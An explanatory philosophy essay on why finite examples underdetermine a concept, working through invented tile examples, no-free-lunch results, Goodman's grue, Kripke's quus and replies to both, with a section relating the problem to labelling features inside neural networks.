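# Grue, Quus and Why Finite Examples Do Not Fix What a Concept Applies To

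## What does it mean for examples to leave a concept open?

People learn many of their concepts from examples. A child hears the word "dog" applied to a few dozen animals and goes on to apply it to others. But any finite set of examples fits more than one concept. It fits the concept the teacher had in mind, and also others that match that concept on every example so far but differ from it in other cases. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the available evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses equally well.

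Two American philosophers gave the problem its best-known forms. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman introduced "grue", a colour word that fits every green thing examined up to a certain time and only blue things otherwise, and asked why nobody makes predictions with it. In 1982 Saul Kripke introduced "quus", an operation that matches addition on small numbers, and asked what makes it true that people who say "plus" mean addition. The problem also arises in practice when researchers describe parts of an artificial neural network in ordinary words, which they usually choose after looking at a small sample of inputs.

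### Concepts as extensions

The extension of a concept is everything it applies to. The extension of "dog" includes all past, present and future dogs, even those nobody will ever examine. Anyone who knew the whole extension could say whether the concept applies in every possible case, so we can treat a concept as a mathematical function that assigns each case exactly one answer, yes or no.

Treating concepts as functions ignores differences in meaning between concepts that apply to the same things. For example, "triangle with three equal sides" and "triangle with three equal angles" differ in meaning, but they apply to the same triangles, so they count as one concept. This doesn't weaken the argument that follows, since if anything it undercounts the competing concepts.

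An example here is a case together with its answer. The intended concept is the one we take the examples to illustrate. A rival concept agrees with it on all the examples but differs from it on some other cases.

### Five labelled tiles

Suppose a teacher sorts tiles for a pupil. Every tile is red or blue, a circle or a square, and large or small, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of tile. A concept assigns yes or no to each kind, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible concepts. These include one that applies to no tile and one that applies to every tile, and most of the others have no name in English.

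The teacher calls some of the tiles "dax", an invented word, and labels five kinds. The large red circle, the small red circle and the large red square are dax. The large blue circle and the small blue square are not. Each label eliminates half of the concepts still in play, so the count falls from 256 to 128, 64, 32, 16 and finally 8. The eight survivors agree about all five labelled kinds. They differ over the three kinds that the teacher has not labelled:

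| Surviving concept | Small red square | Small blue circle | Large blue square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | yes | no | no |
| Red, except small squares | no | no | no |
| Red, or a small circle | yes | yes | no |
| Red, or a large square | yes | no | yes |
| Red, or a small circle, or a large square | yes | yes | yes |
| Large and red, or a small circle | no | yes | no |
| A red circle, or a large square | no | no | yes |
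| A small circle, a large square, or a large red circle | no | yes | yes |

Every column has four yeses and four noes, so a pupil who took a vote among the surviving concepts would get a tie on each unlabelled tile. If the teacher adds that the small red square is dax, four concepts remain, and they still split evenly on each of the other two tiles.

The general count follows the same reasoning. With $n$ yes/no attributes there are $2^n$ possible cases and $2^{2^n}$ concepts. Correct labels for $m$ distinct cases fix $m$ of the answers and leave the remaining $2^n - m$ free, and each free answer can go either way whatever the others are. So $2^{2^n - m}$ concepts remain, and for any unlabelled case exactly half of them include it. (The cases have to be distinct. A second large red circle tells the pupil nothing new.)

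A picture made of 25 black or white squares has only 25 yes/no attributes, but there are 33,554,432 such pictures. A million distinct labelled pictures would cover about 3% of them and leave the labels of more than 32 million open.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the result for any finite number of inputs and outputs, not just for two possible answers. In the paper's example, an unknown function takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18. An observer learns that it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions ($19^{16}$) fit these observations, and they divide equally among the nineteen possible answers for 0, even though most readers will expect the answer to be 0.

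### What a learner has to bring

It follows that no method of guessing can beat chance on unlabelled cases when averaged over every concept that might be the right one. Computer scientists call results of this kind "no free lunch" theorems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives the version for yes/no problems, in which every learner's average score across all such problems is exactly 50% on the cases it has not seen. According to artint.info's *7.6 Limitations*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, a method that guesses at random does as well on average as any other, and so does the method that performs worst on the labelled cases.

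These theorems assume that all concepts get equal weight, which a learner need not accept, so they do not show that learning is impossible. A learner's prior is the weight it gives each hypothesis before seeing the examples. A pupil whose prior is spread evenly over all 256 concepts will give equal weight to the eight that fit the examples, and so will give every unlabelled tile a probability of one half of falling under the concept. Ebtekar and colleagues say that such a learner achieves no generalization at all.

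Suppose the pupil began with nine times as much weight on "red" as on each of the other seven survivors. The labels eliminate concepts but do not change the proportions among those that remain, so "red" now has 9/16 of the weight and each rival has 1/16. Four of the eight concepts, including "red", apply to the small red square, and their combined weight is 12/16. The pupil therefore gives a probability of 75% that the tile is dax. A second pupil, who began with the same ninefold preference for "red, except small squares", gives it 25%. Both pupils reasoned correctly from the same five labels. Their answers differ only because their priors do, and the labels do not show which prior was better.

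### Hume's problem and this one

The puzzle about dax resembles an older one. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, asked what reasoning takes people from observed cases to unobserved ones. Bread that looks a certain way has nourished them so far, and they expect the next loaf to do the same. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs Hume's argument as a dilemma. The inference about the next loaf presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle. Pure reasoning cannot establish this principle, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because every argument from experience to the unobserved already assumes it. Hume concluded that people make such inferences from custom or habit, not reason.

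Suppose we had the guarantee Hume was looking for, that unlabelled tiles resemble labelled ones. The pupil picks up the small red square, which is unlabelled. It differs only in shape from the small red circle, which is dax, and only in colour from the small blue square, which is not dax. The tile closely resembles labelled tiles of both sorts, so the guarantee doesn't help the pupil until somebody adds that resemblance in colour is what counts.

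Hume asked why the future should resemble the past, while the question about dax is which respect it should resemble the past in. Goodman accused Hume of overlooking this second question, because Hume traced valid predictions to past regularities without saying which regularities he meant. "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere," Goodman says in *The New Riddle of Induction*, the lecture in which he presents his puzzle. Answering either question would not answer the other. For example, a pupil who knew for certain that colour had determined every label so far could still ask Hume's question about why it should determine the next.

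The question about dax does not depend on time, either. All eight tiles may lie on the table at once, with three of them unlabelled. Goodman made the same point about his own problem. He treated predicting the future from the past as one case of projecting from any set of cases to others.

### Networks, features and labels

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, called neurons, which pass numbers to one another in successive layers. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight. The weights are set through training rather than by hand. An algorithm adjusts them when the network makes mistakes, so that its performance improves (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

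Engineers can train a network on labelled photographs to classify whether a picture shows a dog. Once training stops, the weights fix an answer for every possible picture, so the network computes one function with one extension. The labelled photographs alone do not determine which function that is. It also depends on the network's design, its starting weights and the training algorithm, which together play the role that a prior plays for the pupil.

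The gap matters most for off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind that was absent or very rare in the data used for training or labelling. If a network was trained only on daylight photographs, a thermal image of a spaniel is off-distribution, but a new daylight photograph of the same spaniel is not. Two networks can agree on nearly all daylight photographs and disagree on thermal images, and a test using only daylight photographs will not reveal the difference.

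Researchers also look inside networks. For each input, every neuron takes a numerical value, called its activation, and a layer's activations form a long list of numbers. A neural feature is a unit, such as a single neuron, or a direction in this activity that researchers treat as standing for something in the input. A direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons, which can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. Researchers turned to directions largely because single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

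Researchers use the word "feature" in quite different ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to neurons, directions and components of larger circuits inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) draws a different distinction, between the internal vehicle that does the representing and the content it represents. Using "feature" for the vehicle and "feature label" for the human description attached to it makes it possible to ask whether the label is correct.

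In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe what makes a neuron's label correct. On their account, a neuron corresponds to the concept of blue if its activation is large whenever the word "blue" occurs and close to zero otherwise, and if raising or lowering it pushes the network's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. "Whenever" and "otherwise" cover every possible input, but a researcher can check only a finite number of them, and so is in the same position as the pupil with five labelled tiles.

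### Three questions about dax

It is easy to run together several different things one might want to know about "dax".

The teacher has a concept in mind, and the pupil, who has five labels, needs a sensible way to choose a hypothesis from the eight surviving concepts. How to choose is a question about evidence and good inference, and it is the one Goodman asked.

We can also ask about the teacher. Suppose she has applied "dax" only to those five tiles and has never considered the other three kinds. What makes it true that she means red by "dax", and not red-except-small-squares? Better inference from the labels will not answer this, because the question is what fact would make an inference correct. Kripke asks this kind of question. In the version retold in Verheggen's *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, a sceptic asks a person who has so far added only numbers below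 57 why "+" meant plus all along and not quus. Hacking (1993), in *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'*, notes that Kripke himself pointed out the contrast with Goodman: Goodman asks why we do not predict that grass will go on being grue, whereas Kripke asks who is to say that we did not mean grue by "green".

Finally, an engineer might train a network on the tiles and find a neuron that is active for the three dax tiles and inactive for the two others. The neuron already has a definite response to each of the eight tiles, including any she hasn't tested, and she wants to know which human concept, if any, it matches. She is not trying to learn what "dax" means, and there need not be a teacher whose intention she could recover.

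The answers can differ. A good rule of inference may lead the pupil to guess "red" when the teacher meant something else, and the engineer's neuron may match neither concept. With only eight kinds of tile, she can test every one and write down the neuron's full extension. In a large network she cannot test every input, and even if she could, there might be no short phrase that describes the result. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may represent concepts for which humans have no words.

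## What does Goodman's grue show about learning from examples?

Goodman presented his puzzle in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He wanted to state the rules that separate good predictions based on experience from bad ones, a more modest aim than guaranteeing that such predictions will come true, which he thought pointless to ask for. He took logic as his model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, he held that people accept a rule of logic because it agrees with the particular inferences they find valid, and that when a rule and an inference conflict, they revise whichever they are less sure of. He wanted rules for learning from experience to meet the same standard.

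Finding that some As are B doesn't always support the claim that all As are B. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that supports the claim that all copper does, but if one man in a room is a third son, that doesn't support the claim that all the men in the room are third sons. The two inferences have the same form, so something other than form must explain why only the first is good. Goodman then produced a harder case, in which a good inference and a bad one start from the same observations.

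### Grue and bleen

Goodman invented two predicates (words or phrases that are true of some things and not of others). Both refer to a fixed time t, such as the start of 2030.

- A thing is grue if it is observed before t and is green, or is not observed before t and is blue.
- A thing is bleen if it is observed before t and is blue, or is not observed before t and is green.

| | Observed before t | Not observed before t |
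|---|---|---|
| Green thing | grue | bleen |
| Blue thing | bleen | grue |

Nothing has to change colour to be grue. A green emerald that a jeweller examined in 2026 is grue, and it will still be grue in 2035, because it is green and she examined it before t. An emerald that a miner first digs up in 2035 is grue only if it is blue, and in that case it may have been blue for millions of years.

Suppose people have examined a thousand emeralds, all before t, and every one was green. Then every one was also grue. If we put "emerald" for A and "green" for B in the rule, the thousand stones support the claim that all emeralds are green. If we put "grue" for B instead, the same stones support the claim that all emeralds are grue. The two claims conflict over every emerald that nobody observes before t. The first implies that the miner's emerald will be green, and the second implies that it will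 be blue.

The rule can support any prediction, given a suitable predicate. *Induction With and Without Natural Properties* (Thorn and Schurz, 2024) constructs one by joining "is in the sample" to any other predicate with "or". All thousand emeralds in the sample are either in the sample or made of chocolate. The rule therefore supports the claim that all emeralds are either in the sample or made of chocolate, which implies that those outside the sample are made of chocolate.

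Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved cases. Everybody treats "green" as projectible and "grue" as unprojectible, and Goodman asked what makes them different.

### The objection that grue mentions a time

Many people first object that grue is a cheat, because its definition mentions a date and green has nothing to do with dates. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made this objection in 1947. He suggested that the projectible predicates are the purely qualitative ones, which do not refer to particular times, places or objects.

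Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, thinks that grue would soon have disappeared from philosophy if Goodman had not had an answer to the objection that "grue" is more complicated than "green". People had long known that a pattern can continue in more than one way. Goodman's reply was new, and it starts from the point that we count "grue" as the complicated word only because we began with "green".

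Imagine people who grow up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words and have no words for green and blue. To explain our words to them, we would read the table in the other direction:

- A thing is green if it is observed before t and is grue, or is not observed before t and is bleen.
- A thing is blue if it is observed before t and is bleen, or is not observed before t and is grue.

These definitions are correct. Among things observed before t, the grue ones are exactly the green ones, and among all other things, the bleen ones are exactly the green ones. But now the definitions of "green" and "blue" mention a date. If we swap "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" throughout, each pair of definitions turns into the other pair. Any test based only on how people define their words will therefore count against "green" in one language exactly as it counts against "grue" in the other.

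Norton explains that speakers who use "grue" and "bleen" can have their own word for sameness. Suppose one emerald is found in 2026 and another in 2035. By these speakers' standard, the two match if both are grue but not if both are green, since the first green emerald is grue and the second is bleen. So it doesn't help to say that two green emeralds are the same colour and two grue ones are not.

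The symmetry concerns definitions, and green and grue might still differ in other ways. Richard Swinburne pointed out in 1968 that a person can tell whether a stone is green without knowing the date, but can't tell whether it is grue. He proposed that when two predictions conflict, we should prefer the one whose predicate people can apply without such information.

Thorn and Schurz show that this proposal has two problems. First, it blocks some good inferences, such as using a random sample to estimate what share of a large group was born in France, because "born in France" refers to a particular place. Second, Swinburne's priority rule can't choose between "born in France" and its grue-like rivals, because they all refer to particular times or places.

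The proposal also allows bad inferences. Suppose a gemmologist describes the mass and shape of each of the thousand emeralds in enough detail that no other stone fits any of the descriptions. The predicate "fits one of these thousand descriptions, or is blue" mentions no time or place, and all thousand emeralds satisfy it. But anyone who projects it to the other emeralds must predict that they are blue.

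### What the emeralds do to the odds

Probability theory makes it possible to say exactly how much the thousand emeralds contribute. Let $E$ be the evidence that all thousand were green. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the odds between the two hypotheses after the evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{all green}\mid E)}{P(\text{all grue}\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid \text{all green})}{P(E\mid \text{all grue})}\times\frac{P(\text{all green})}{P(\text{all grue})}$$

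The last fraction, the prior odds, is the ratio of the learner's priors. The fraction before it compares the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. A thousand emeralds examined before t are certain to be green whether all emeralds are green or all are grue, so both probabilities are 1 and the fraction is 1. A learner who began with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of "all green" still has odds of 999 to 1 after a thousand emeralds, and would have the same odds after a million.

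The emeralds do count heavily against other rivals. For example, the hypothesis that each emerald independently has an even chance of being green gives the first green emerald a probability of only one half, so that emerald doubles the odds in favour of "all green". Ten green emeralds multiply the odds by 1,024, and a thousand multiply them by a number with 302 digits. But as with the dax tiles, examples can't separate hypotheses that agree about all of them.

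Odds of 999 to 1 also favor green less than they seem to, because there is a version of grue for every date. Suppose the learner considers one version for each of the next thousand days, and gives "all green" 999 times as much weight as each of them. The thousand versions, all of which imply that an emerald first observed after the thousandth day will be blue, together have slightly more weight than "all green". The learner therefore gives slightly less than an even chance that such an emerald will be green. To predict green far into the future, a learner has to give all the grue hypotheses combined a small weight.

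Goodman held that green emeralds support "all emeralds are green" but give no support to "all emeralds are grue". Sober's *No Model, No Inference* shows that on the probabilistic account they support both. Suppose the prior probabilities are 9.99% for "all green", 0.01% for "all grue" and 90% for everything else, and that observing a thousand green emeralds rules out everything else. Both hypotheses then become ten times as probable, with "all green" rising to 99.9% and "all grue" to 0.1%.

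This seems less strange once we see that an example can support a generalization without giving any evidence about unseen cases. Suppose each of two balls got its colour from a separate toss of a fair coin, green for heads and red for tails. The probability that both are green is 25%. We look at one ball, see that it is green, and the probability rises to 50%. But the chance that the other ball is green is still 50%, as it was before we looked. The observation supported the generalization only by ruling out one way it could be false, and gave no evidence about the unseen ball. Green emeralds support "all emeralds are grue" in the same limited sense.

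Goodman's question about projectibility concerns unobserved cases. Sober argues that observed emeralds bear on unobserved ones only if we assume something about what connects their colours. For example, we may assume that emeralds share a microscopic structure that determines their colour.

The preference for "all green" now depends on the prior, and Sober doubts that a prior can justify it. If the prior is only one person's degree of confidence, it gives nobody else a reason to agree. If it is an objective probability, some chance process should have given emeralds their colours, and we can't say what that process was. He thinks people find "all green" more plausible because of theories they already hold about minerals. But those theories also cover unobserved cases, so a record of past emeralds can't establish them on its own. Another common suggestion is to give simpler hypotheses more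 weight, but the symmetry argument applies here too, since a grue speaker will find "grue" the simpler word.

### Entrenchment

Goodman's answer relied on how people had used the predicates in the past. They had made many predictions using "green" and almost none using "grue". He called a predicate entrenched if it had a substantial record of such use. When two hypotheses conflict and fit the evidence equally well, the one with the better-entrenched predicate overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible if it has some supporting instances, no counterexamples and some cases left to examine, and if better-entrenched hypotheses override all its competitors. By this test, "all emeralds are green" is projectible but "all emeralds are grue" is not.

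The record has to count the predictions people actually made, because "green" and "grue" would tie on success alone. Whenever someone correctly predicted before t that an emerald would be green, the prediction that it would be grue would also have come true, but nobody made it. Goodman pooled the records of predicates that apply to the same things, so French predictions about *vert* emeralds count in favour of "green".

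The most common complaint is that this makes good reasoning depend on a historical accident. If our ancestors had used "grue" for thousands of years, it would now be the entrenched predicate, and the same rule applied to the same thousand emeralds would favour the prediction that the miner's stone will be blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Goodman's answer resembles Hume's appeal to custom. It describes how people in fact choose predicates, and Goodman did not believe any deeper justification was available.

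Goodman's appeal to entrenched predicates is plausible as a description. But the miner wants to know what colour a buried stone will be, and that doesn't depend on which words people have used. Goodman doesn't explain why entrenched predicates should continue to work, beyond the fact that we rely on them.

Entrenchment also gives little guidance about new predicates. When physicists discovered superconductivity in 1911, nobody had a history of successful predictions about which materials were superconducting. Goodman allowed a new predicate to inherit entrenchment from an established one that is suitably related to it, which covers some cases. But when hypotheses using two new predicates conflict and neither predicate inherits more entrenchment than the other, his definitions class both hypotheses as nonprojectible, so the rule supports neither prediction. Yet scientists often have to choose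 between such hypotheses when a concept is new and the data are few.

### Jackson's reply: the emeralds are grue only because someone observed them

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson argued in 1975 that no predicate is unprojectible in itself, and that the trouble with grue comes from the sample. Suppose every lobster you have ever seen was red, because you have only seen lobsters on plates. You shouldn't conclude that lobsters in the sea are red. Nothing is wrong with the predicate "red", but you know the lobsters you saw would not have been red if nobody had cooked them.

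Jackson applied the same thought to grue. An emerald that a jeweller examined in 2026 would still have been green if nobody had observed it before t. But a green thing that nobody observes before t is bleen, so the emerald would not have been grue. On Jackson's account, we may not project a property from a sample if we know that the things in it would have lacked the property had they not been sampled. The same applies if we know that they would have lacked it without some other feature that sets the sample apart, such as being cooked.

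This condition gives a sensible answer even for someone who detects grue more directly than green. Thorn and Schurz imagine Tamara, whose only colour instrument is a sensor that registers whether things are grue. She finds that all the emeralds in her sample are grue, without knowing whether t has passed. Later she learns that she examined them all before t, and infers that they are green. She should still predict that other emeralds are green, even though she had to infer the colour of those in her sample. Jackson's condition gives this result because it depends on what the emeralds would have been like if they had not been examined, not on how she learned their colour.

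A grue speaker might repeat the symmetry argument and insist that an emerald would have been grue, and therefore blue, if no one had observed it. Warren's *Gruesome Counterfactuals* (2021) examines two versions of this objection.

In Adina Roskies's version, the difficulty is how we know that our claim about unobserved emeralds is the true one. Warren replies that this is a disagreement about the world. Someone who thinks the jeweller's emerald would have been blue if nobody had looked at it believes that observation affects the colour of gems. Goodman's symmetrical definitions do not support that belief, and chemistry and optics count against it. Unless we must doubt everything at once, we can use what we already know to assess a newly invented predicate.

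Christopher Dorst's version starts from a standard theory of "would have" statements. On this theory, what would have happened if nobody had observed the emerald depends on what happens in the most similar possible situations where nobody observed it. A grue speaker may judge similarity differently, and count a situation where the emerald is unobserved and blue as closer to ours. Warren answers that such a person no longer means what we mean by "similar" or "would", so the two sides aren't contradicting each other. He adds that the new meanings are a bad guide to action. If t is the start of 2020, people who relied on them would have expected emeralds first seen after that date to be blue, and would have found them green.

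That example is persuasive partly because 2020 has passed. For a future date, Warren relies on the assumption that the grue speaker agrees with us about all the physical facts and disagrees only about similarity. If the grue speaker also disagrees about the colour of emeralds that nobody has seen yet, the dispute is again about the world, and we have to appeal to background knowledge. Warren accepts that Jackson's account draws on such knowledge and that this knowledge itself eventually needs explaining.

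Jackson's condition also permits some bad predictions. Call a thing an emerose if it is an emerald observed before t or a rose not observed before t. All the emeroses observed so far are green, and they would have been green even if nobody had observed them. But it would be absurd to conclude that all emeroses are green, since the rest are roses. Jackson and Robert Pargetter revised the condition in 1980 to deal with this case. The gemmologist's predicate, "fits one of these thousand descriptions, or is blue", is still a problem. An emerald would have had the same mass and shape if nobody had sampled it, so it would still have fitted its description. Thorn and Schurz conclude that a condition like Jackson's may be necessary for projecting a predicate but can't be sufficient.

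Their own proposal keeps his idea and asks which predictions are reliable when the sampling is good. The sample must be random, and drawing it must not alter the intrinsic properties of things, which are those that depend only on what the thing itself is like. In computer simulations, they drew 100 members at random from a population of 10,000, repeating this a million times for each possible frequency of a property G. For every frequency, the average gap between the frequency of G in the sample and in the population was at most 4 percentage points.

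One grue-like property belongs to anything that is either in the sample and G, or outside the sample and not G. If all 10,000 members of a population are G and 100 are sampled, those 100 have the grue-like property and the other 9,900 lack it. Extrapolating from the sample gives a frequency of 100%, but the true frequency is 1%.

The simulation doesn't show which property should play the role of G. Thorn and Schurz point out that if they had fixed the grue-like property first and drawn the sample afterwards, that property would have been the reliable one. They rule this out for green because they hold that green is intrinsic and grue is not, a claim they rest on common sense and established science. Their result makes good use of this difference, but a learner has to know about it already. It remains open whether some properties are objectively special in this way.

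### Norton's reply: complete symmetry would leave nothing to choose between

Norton argues that grue poses no new problem for learning, whether the symmetry in the definitions extends to all facts about the world or some facts break it.

If no facts break the symmetry between green and grue, we could rewrite all of science in grue terms, and every true statement in our current version would have a counterpart in the grue version. Physicists often meet pairs of descriptions like this and usually conclude that both describe the same facts.

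Norton's illustration is a world in which all lengths and durations double overnight and all masses halve. If we leave gravity aside, the laws of physics keep the same form and constants. Light takes twice as long to cross a room, but clocks run at half speed, so nobody can notice. We could describe this as a real expansion, or say that nothing happened except that we began to measure in units half the size. Norton sees no factual difference between the two descriptions.

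Norton uses the example to define a predicate similar to grue. An emerald reflects green light with a frequency of about 550 trillion cycles per second. Under the description in which everything doubles at t, an emerald seen after t reflects light at half that frequency, which is infrared. Norton calls things "green#" if they are green before t and infrared after it. Every eye, prism and colour chart changes to match, so no experiment could determine whether emeralds are green or green#.

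A thousand emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are green#" equally. This is harmless because the two statements describe the same stones in different units, just as 1 inch and 2.54 centimetres describe the same length. Even if the descriptions really differed, no statement in either version of science could express the difference, and we shouldn't expect any method of learning to detect it.

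In ordinary life, however, many facts break the symmetry. Norton mentions that gems of the same type generally share their physical properties, including their colour, and that no such regularity holds for grue-like properties. A learning method that uses this fact can favour green over grue. Goodman's symmetry therefore defeats only methods that can't draw on such facts, such as the rule that infers "all As are B" from "some As are B" whatever B is.

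Norton seems right about this, but the two hypotheses Goodman started with belong to the ordinary case. They disagree about what the miner will see in 2035, so they can't be two descriptions of the same facts. To choose between them, we need to know that gems of one type share a colour, which is another generalization from examples. People have examined many types of gem and found each fairly uniform, but always before t, so their observations fit equally well with the claim that gems of one type are alike in being grue or bleen.

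Norton acknowledges that explaining how we know the fact about gems requires further inferences in gemmology and chemistry. He treats this as part of the old problem of induction, and believes that no universal rule will solve it, because each inference is justified by some fact about its own subject matter.

The calculation with the odds is unaffected, because it does not depend on the symmetry and needs only two hypotheses that agree about every emerald so far. A person who starts with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of "all grue" will see a thousand green emeralds and still expect the miner's to be blue. We could tell this person that gems of the same type share a colour, but they would ask why they should believe that rather than its grue counterpart.

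## What does Kripke's quus add?

Someone who expects the miner's emerald to be blue has probably made a bad prediction about the stone, but both sides of the dispute understand the words "green" and "blue". In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raised a doubt about the words themselves. He drew it from the later work of the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had worried that any action can fit a rule under some interpretation of the rule.

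### 68 + 57

Suppose Jones has done many additions, but never with a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some limit of this kind, and a low one keeps the example simple.) Somebody asks her to add 68 and 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her she should have said 5.

His reason is that she may never have used "+" for addition. Perhaps she used it for another function, quus, which Kripke wrote with a circled plus sign:

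$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Every answer Jones has given fits quus as well as it fits plus. If she meant quus before and wants to go on using "+" the same way, she should answer 5.

Plus and quus differ on most pairs of numbers. The whole numbers from 0 to 99 form 100 × 100 = 10,000 ordered pairs. Plus and quus agree on the 57 × 57 = 3,249 pairs in which both numbers are below 57. In the other 6,751 pairs, at least one number is 57 or more, so the sum is at least 57, while quus gives 5. The two functions therefore differ on about two thirds of the pairs, but on none that Jones has tried. For the whole numbers from 0 to 999, they agree on only about 0.3% of the pairs.

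The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, just as Jones can accept that 68 quus 57 is 5. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes whether 125 is the sum of the two numbers, which nobody disputes, from whether 125 is the right answer to "68 + 57", which depends on what Jones meant by "+".

The puzzle also arises outside arithmetic. In Kripke's other example, which Verheggen retells, a "tabair" is a table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or a chair that is. If Jones has never been to Paris, every table she has called a "table" was also a tabair, and she probably never thought about the Eiffel Tower when she learned the word.

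### Why this goes beyond grue

Kripke agreed that the sceptic's suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact must make it false, and the sceptic asks Jones what that fact is.

A learner who wonders whether all emeralds are grue lacks information, and would know the answer if she knew the colour of every emerald, including the ones still underground. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Kripke's sceptic grants Jones faultless memory and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour that might bear on what she meant. If she still can't find a fact that makes it plus rather than quus, he concludes that no such fact exists, which would mean that Jones isn't missing any information about what she meant.

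The sceptic asks what Jones meant in the past because the two of them need to understand each other's words now to discuss the problem. But if nothing made it true yesterday that she meant plus, nothing makes it true today, and the same goes for everyone else and every other word. The conclusion is that nobody means anything by any word. This seems to refute itself, since if it were true, the sentence stating it would be meaningless. Kripke called it "insane and intolerable", so the task is to find where the argument goes wrong, or how to accept some part of the conclusion.

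Philosophers disagree about whether the puzzle is about facts or knowledge. According to Verheggen's summary, Hannah Ginsborg thinks it starts from Jones's inability to show that 125 correctly continues her earlier uses of "+". On this reading, if Jones doesn't know how to go on, she doesn't understand the sign, and so can't mean anything by it. Ginsborg answers that a person can know how to go on without first knowing what she meant. Alexander Miller defends the usual reading, on which the puzzle is about facts and the questioning of Jones is only a dramatic device for asking what they are.

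Jones might say that she was following an instruction she had learned for adding two numbers, which was to make a heap of marbles for each, push the heaps together and count the result. The sceptic asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting except when one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the result is 5. If she explains "count" with another instruction, he can ask the same question about the words in it. A mental picture doesn't settle what she meant either, because a picture of a green patch can serve as a sample of green or of grue. Kripke also rejected appeals to the simplicity of plus and to the workings of adding machines.

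### Two conditions on an answer

Kripke required any proposed fact to meet two conditions.

A fact that makes it true that Jones meant plus by "+" has to fix the right extension. That extension is an infinite set of triples, which includes (2, 2, 4), (55, 55, 110) and (68, 57, 125) but not (68, 57, 5). A fact that fits plus and quus equally well therefore cannot make it true that Jones meant plus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this requirement the extensionality condition, and most philosophers accept it.

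The fact must also show why 125 is the correct answer, not just why Jones gave it. If a blow to the head caused her to say "125", the blow would explain why she said it but not why it was right. This requirement is called the normativity condition, and philosophers disagree about how much it demands. On a strong reading, meaning plus by "+" obliges Jones to answer 125. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, doubts that meaning creates obligations. In his view, using a word incorrectly may be no more than applying it to something outside its extension.

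Kripke seems to have wanted something weaker than an obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* reports that he told a seminar in 2021 that he meant only a conditional "ought": if Jones wants to keep to what she meant, she ought to say 125. On that reading, a fact that fixed the extension would explain much of why she ought to say 125, and arithmetic would explain the rest. The fact would still have to be able to guide Jones when she works out an answer.

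### What Jones would have said

The most widely discussed reply appeals to dispositions. A disposition is what a person or system would do in given circumstances, whether or not those circumstances arise. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, Jones had never added 68 and 57, but she would have said "125" if somebody had asked her to. On this view, that disposition makes it true that she meant plus.

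This defeats the sceptic's original hypothesis. Jones's past answers only cover numbers up to 56, but her dispositions cover much larger ones, and they fit plus and not quus. They also rule out every other rival that differs from plus on numbers she can easily add. Kripke gave two arguments that they still don't single out plus.

**Jones's dispositions to add are limited.** Some numbers are too long for her to take in. If she read two digits a second without a break for eighty years, she would get through about five billion digits. She would not live long enough to read two numbers of six billion digits each, let alone add them. So the sceptic can propose a new function that equals plus for every pair Jones could add and 5 for all others. Her dispositions fit this function exactly as well as they fit plus.

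Boghossian calls such numbers inaccessible. He argues that writing enormous numbers in a few symbols, as powers of ten, doesn't solve the problem. Jones would have to define that notation in terms whose meaning was already fixed, and even with it there will be a largest number she can compute with.

Simon Blackburn objected in 1984 that ordinary things have unlimited dispositions. A glass would break if struck at any of infinitely many angles, and it would break on a planet of Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Jones's disposition to add, he suggested, might also extend to sums she will never reach. Boghossian replies that we can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing anything about the glass, but to imagine Jones answering the long question, we have to give her a different brain and a different lifespan. If that were allowed, we could credit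 a tortoise with the ability to overtake a hare because a much bigger and faster tortoise would do so.

Others have pointed out that a disposition can exist while something blocks it. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, though it won't break when dropped, and perhaps Jones's mortality blocks a disposition in the same way. Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird object, and Boghossian agrees, that the foam is outside the glass, whereas the limits on Jones's memory and attention belong to Jones.

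Blackburn also suggested that the answer for a very long sum is the one we would reach by repeating the procedures that Jones is disposed to use. Adding long numbers only requires adding digits and carrying, many times over. But the sceptic can ask which procedure that is, since everything Jones does with the columns she can reach fits both "always carry" and "carry, up to the six-billionth column".

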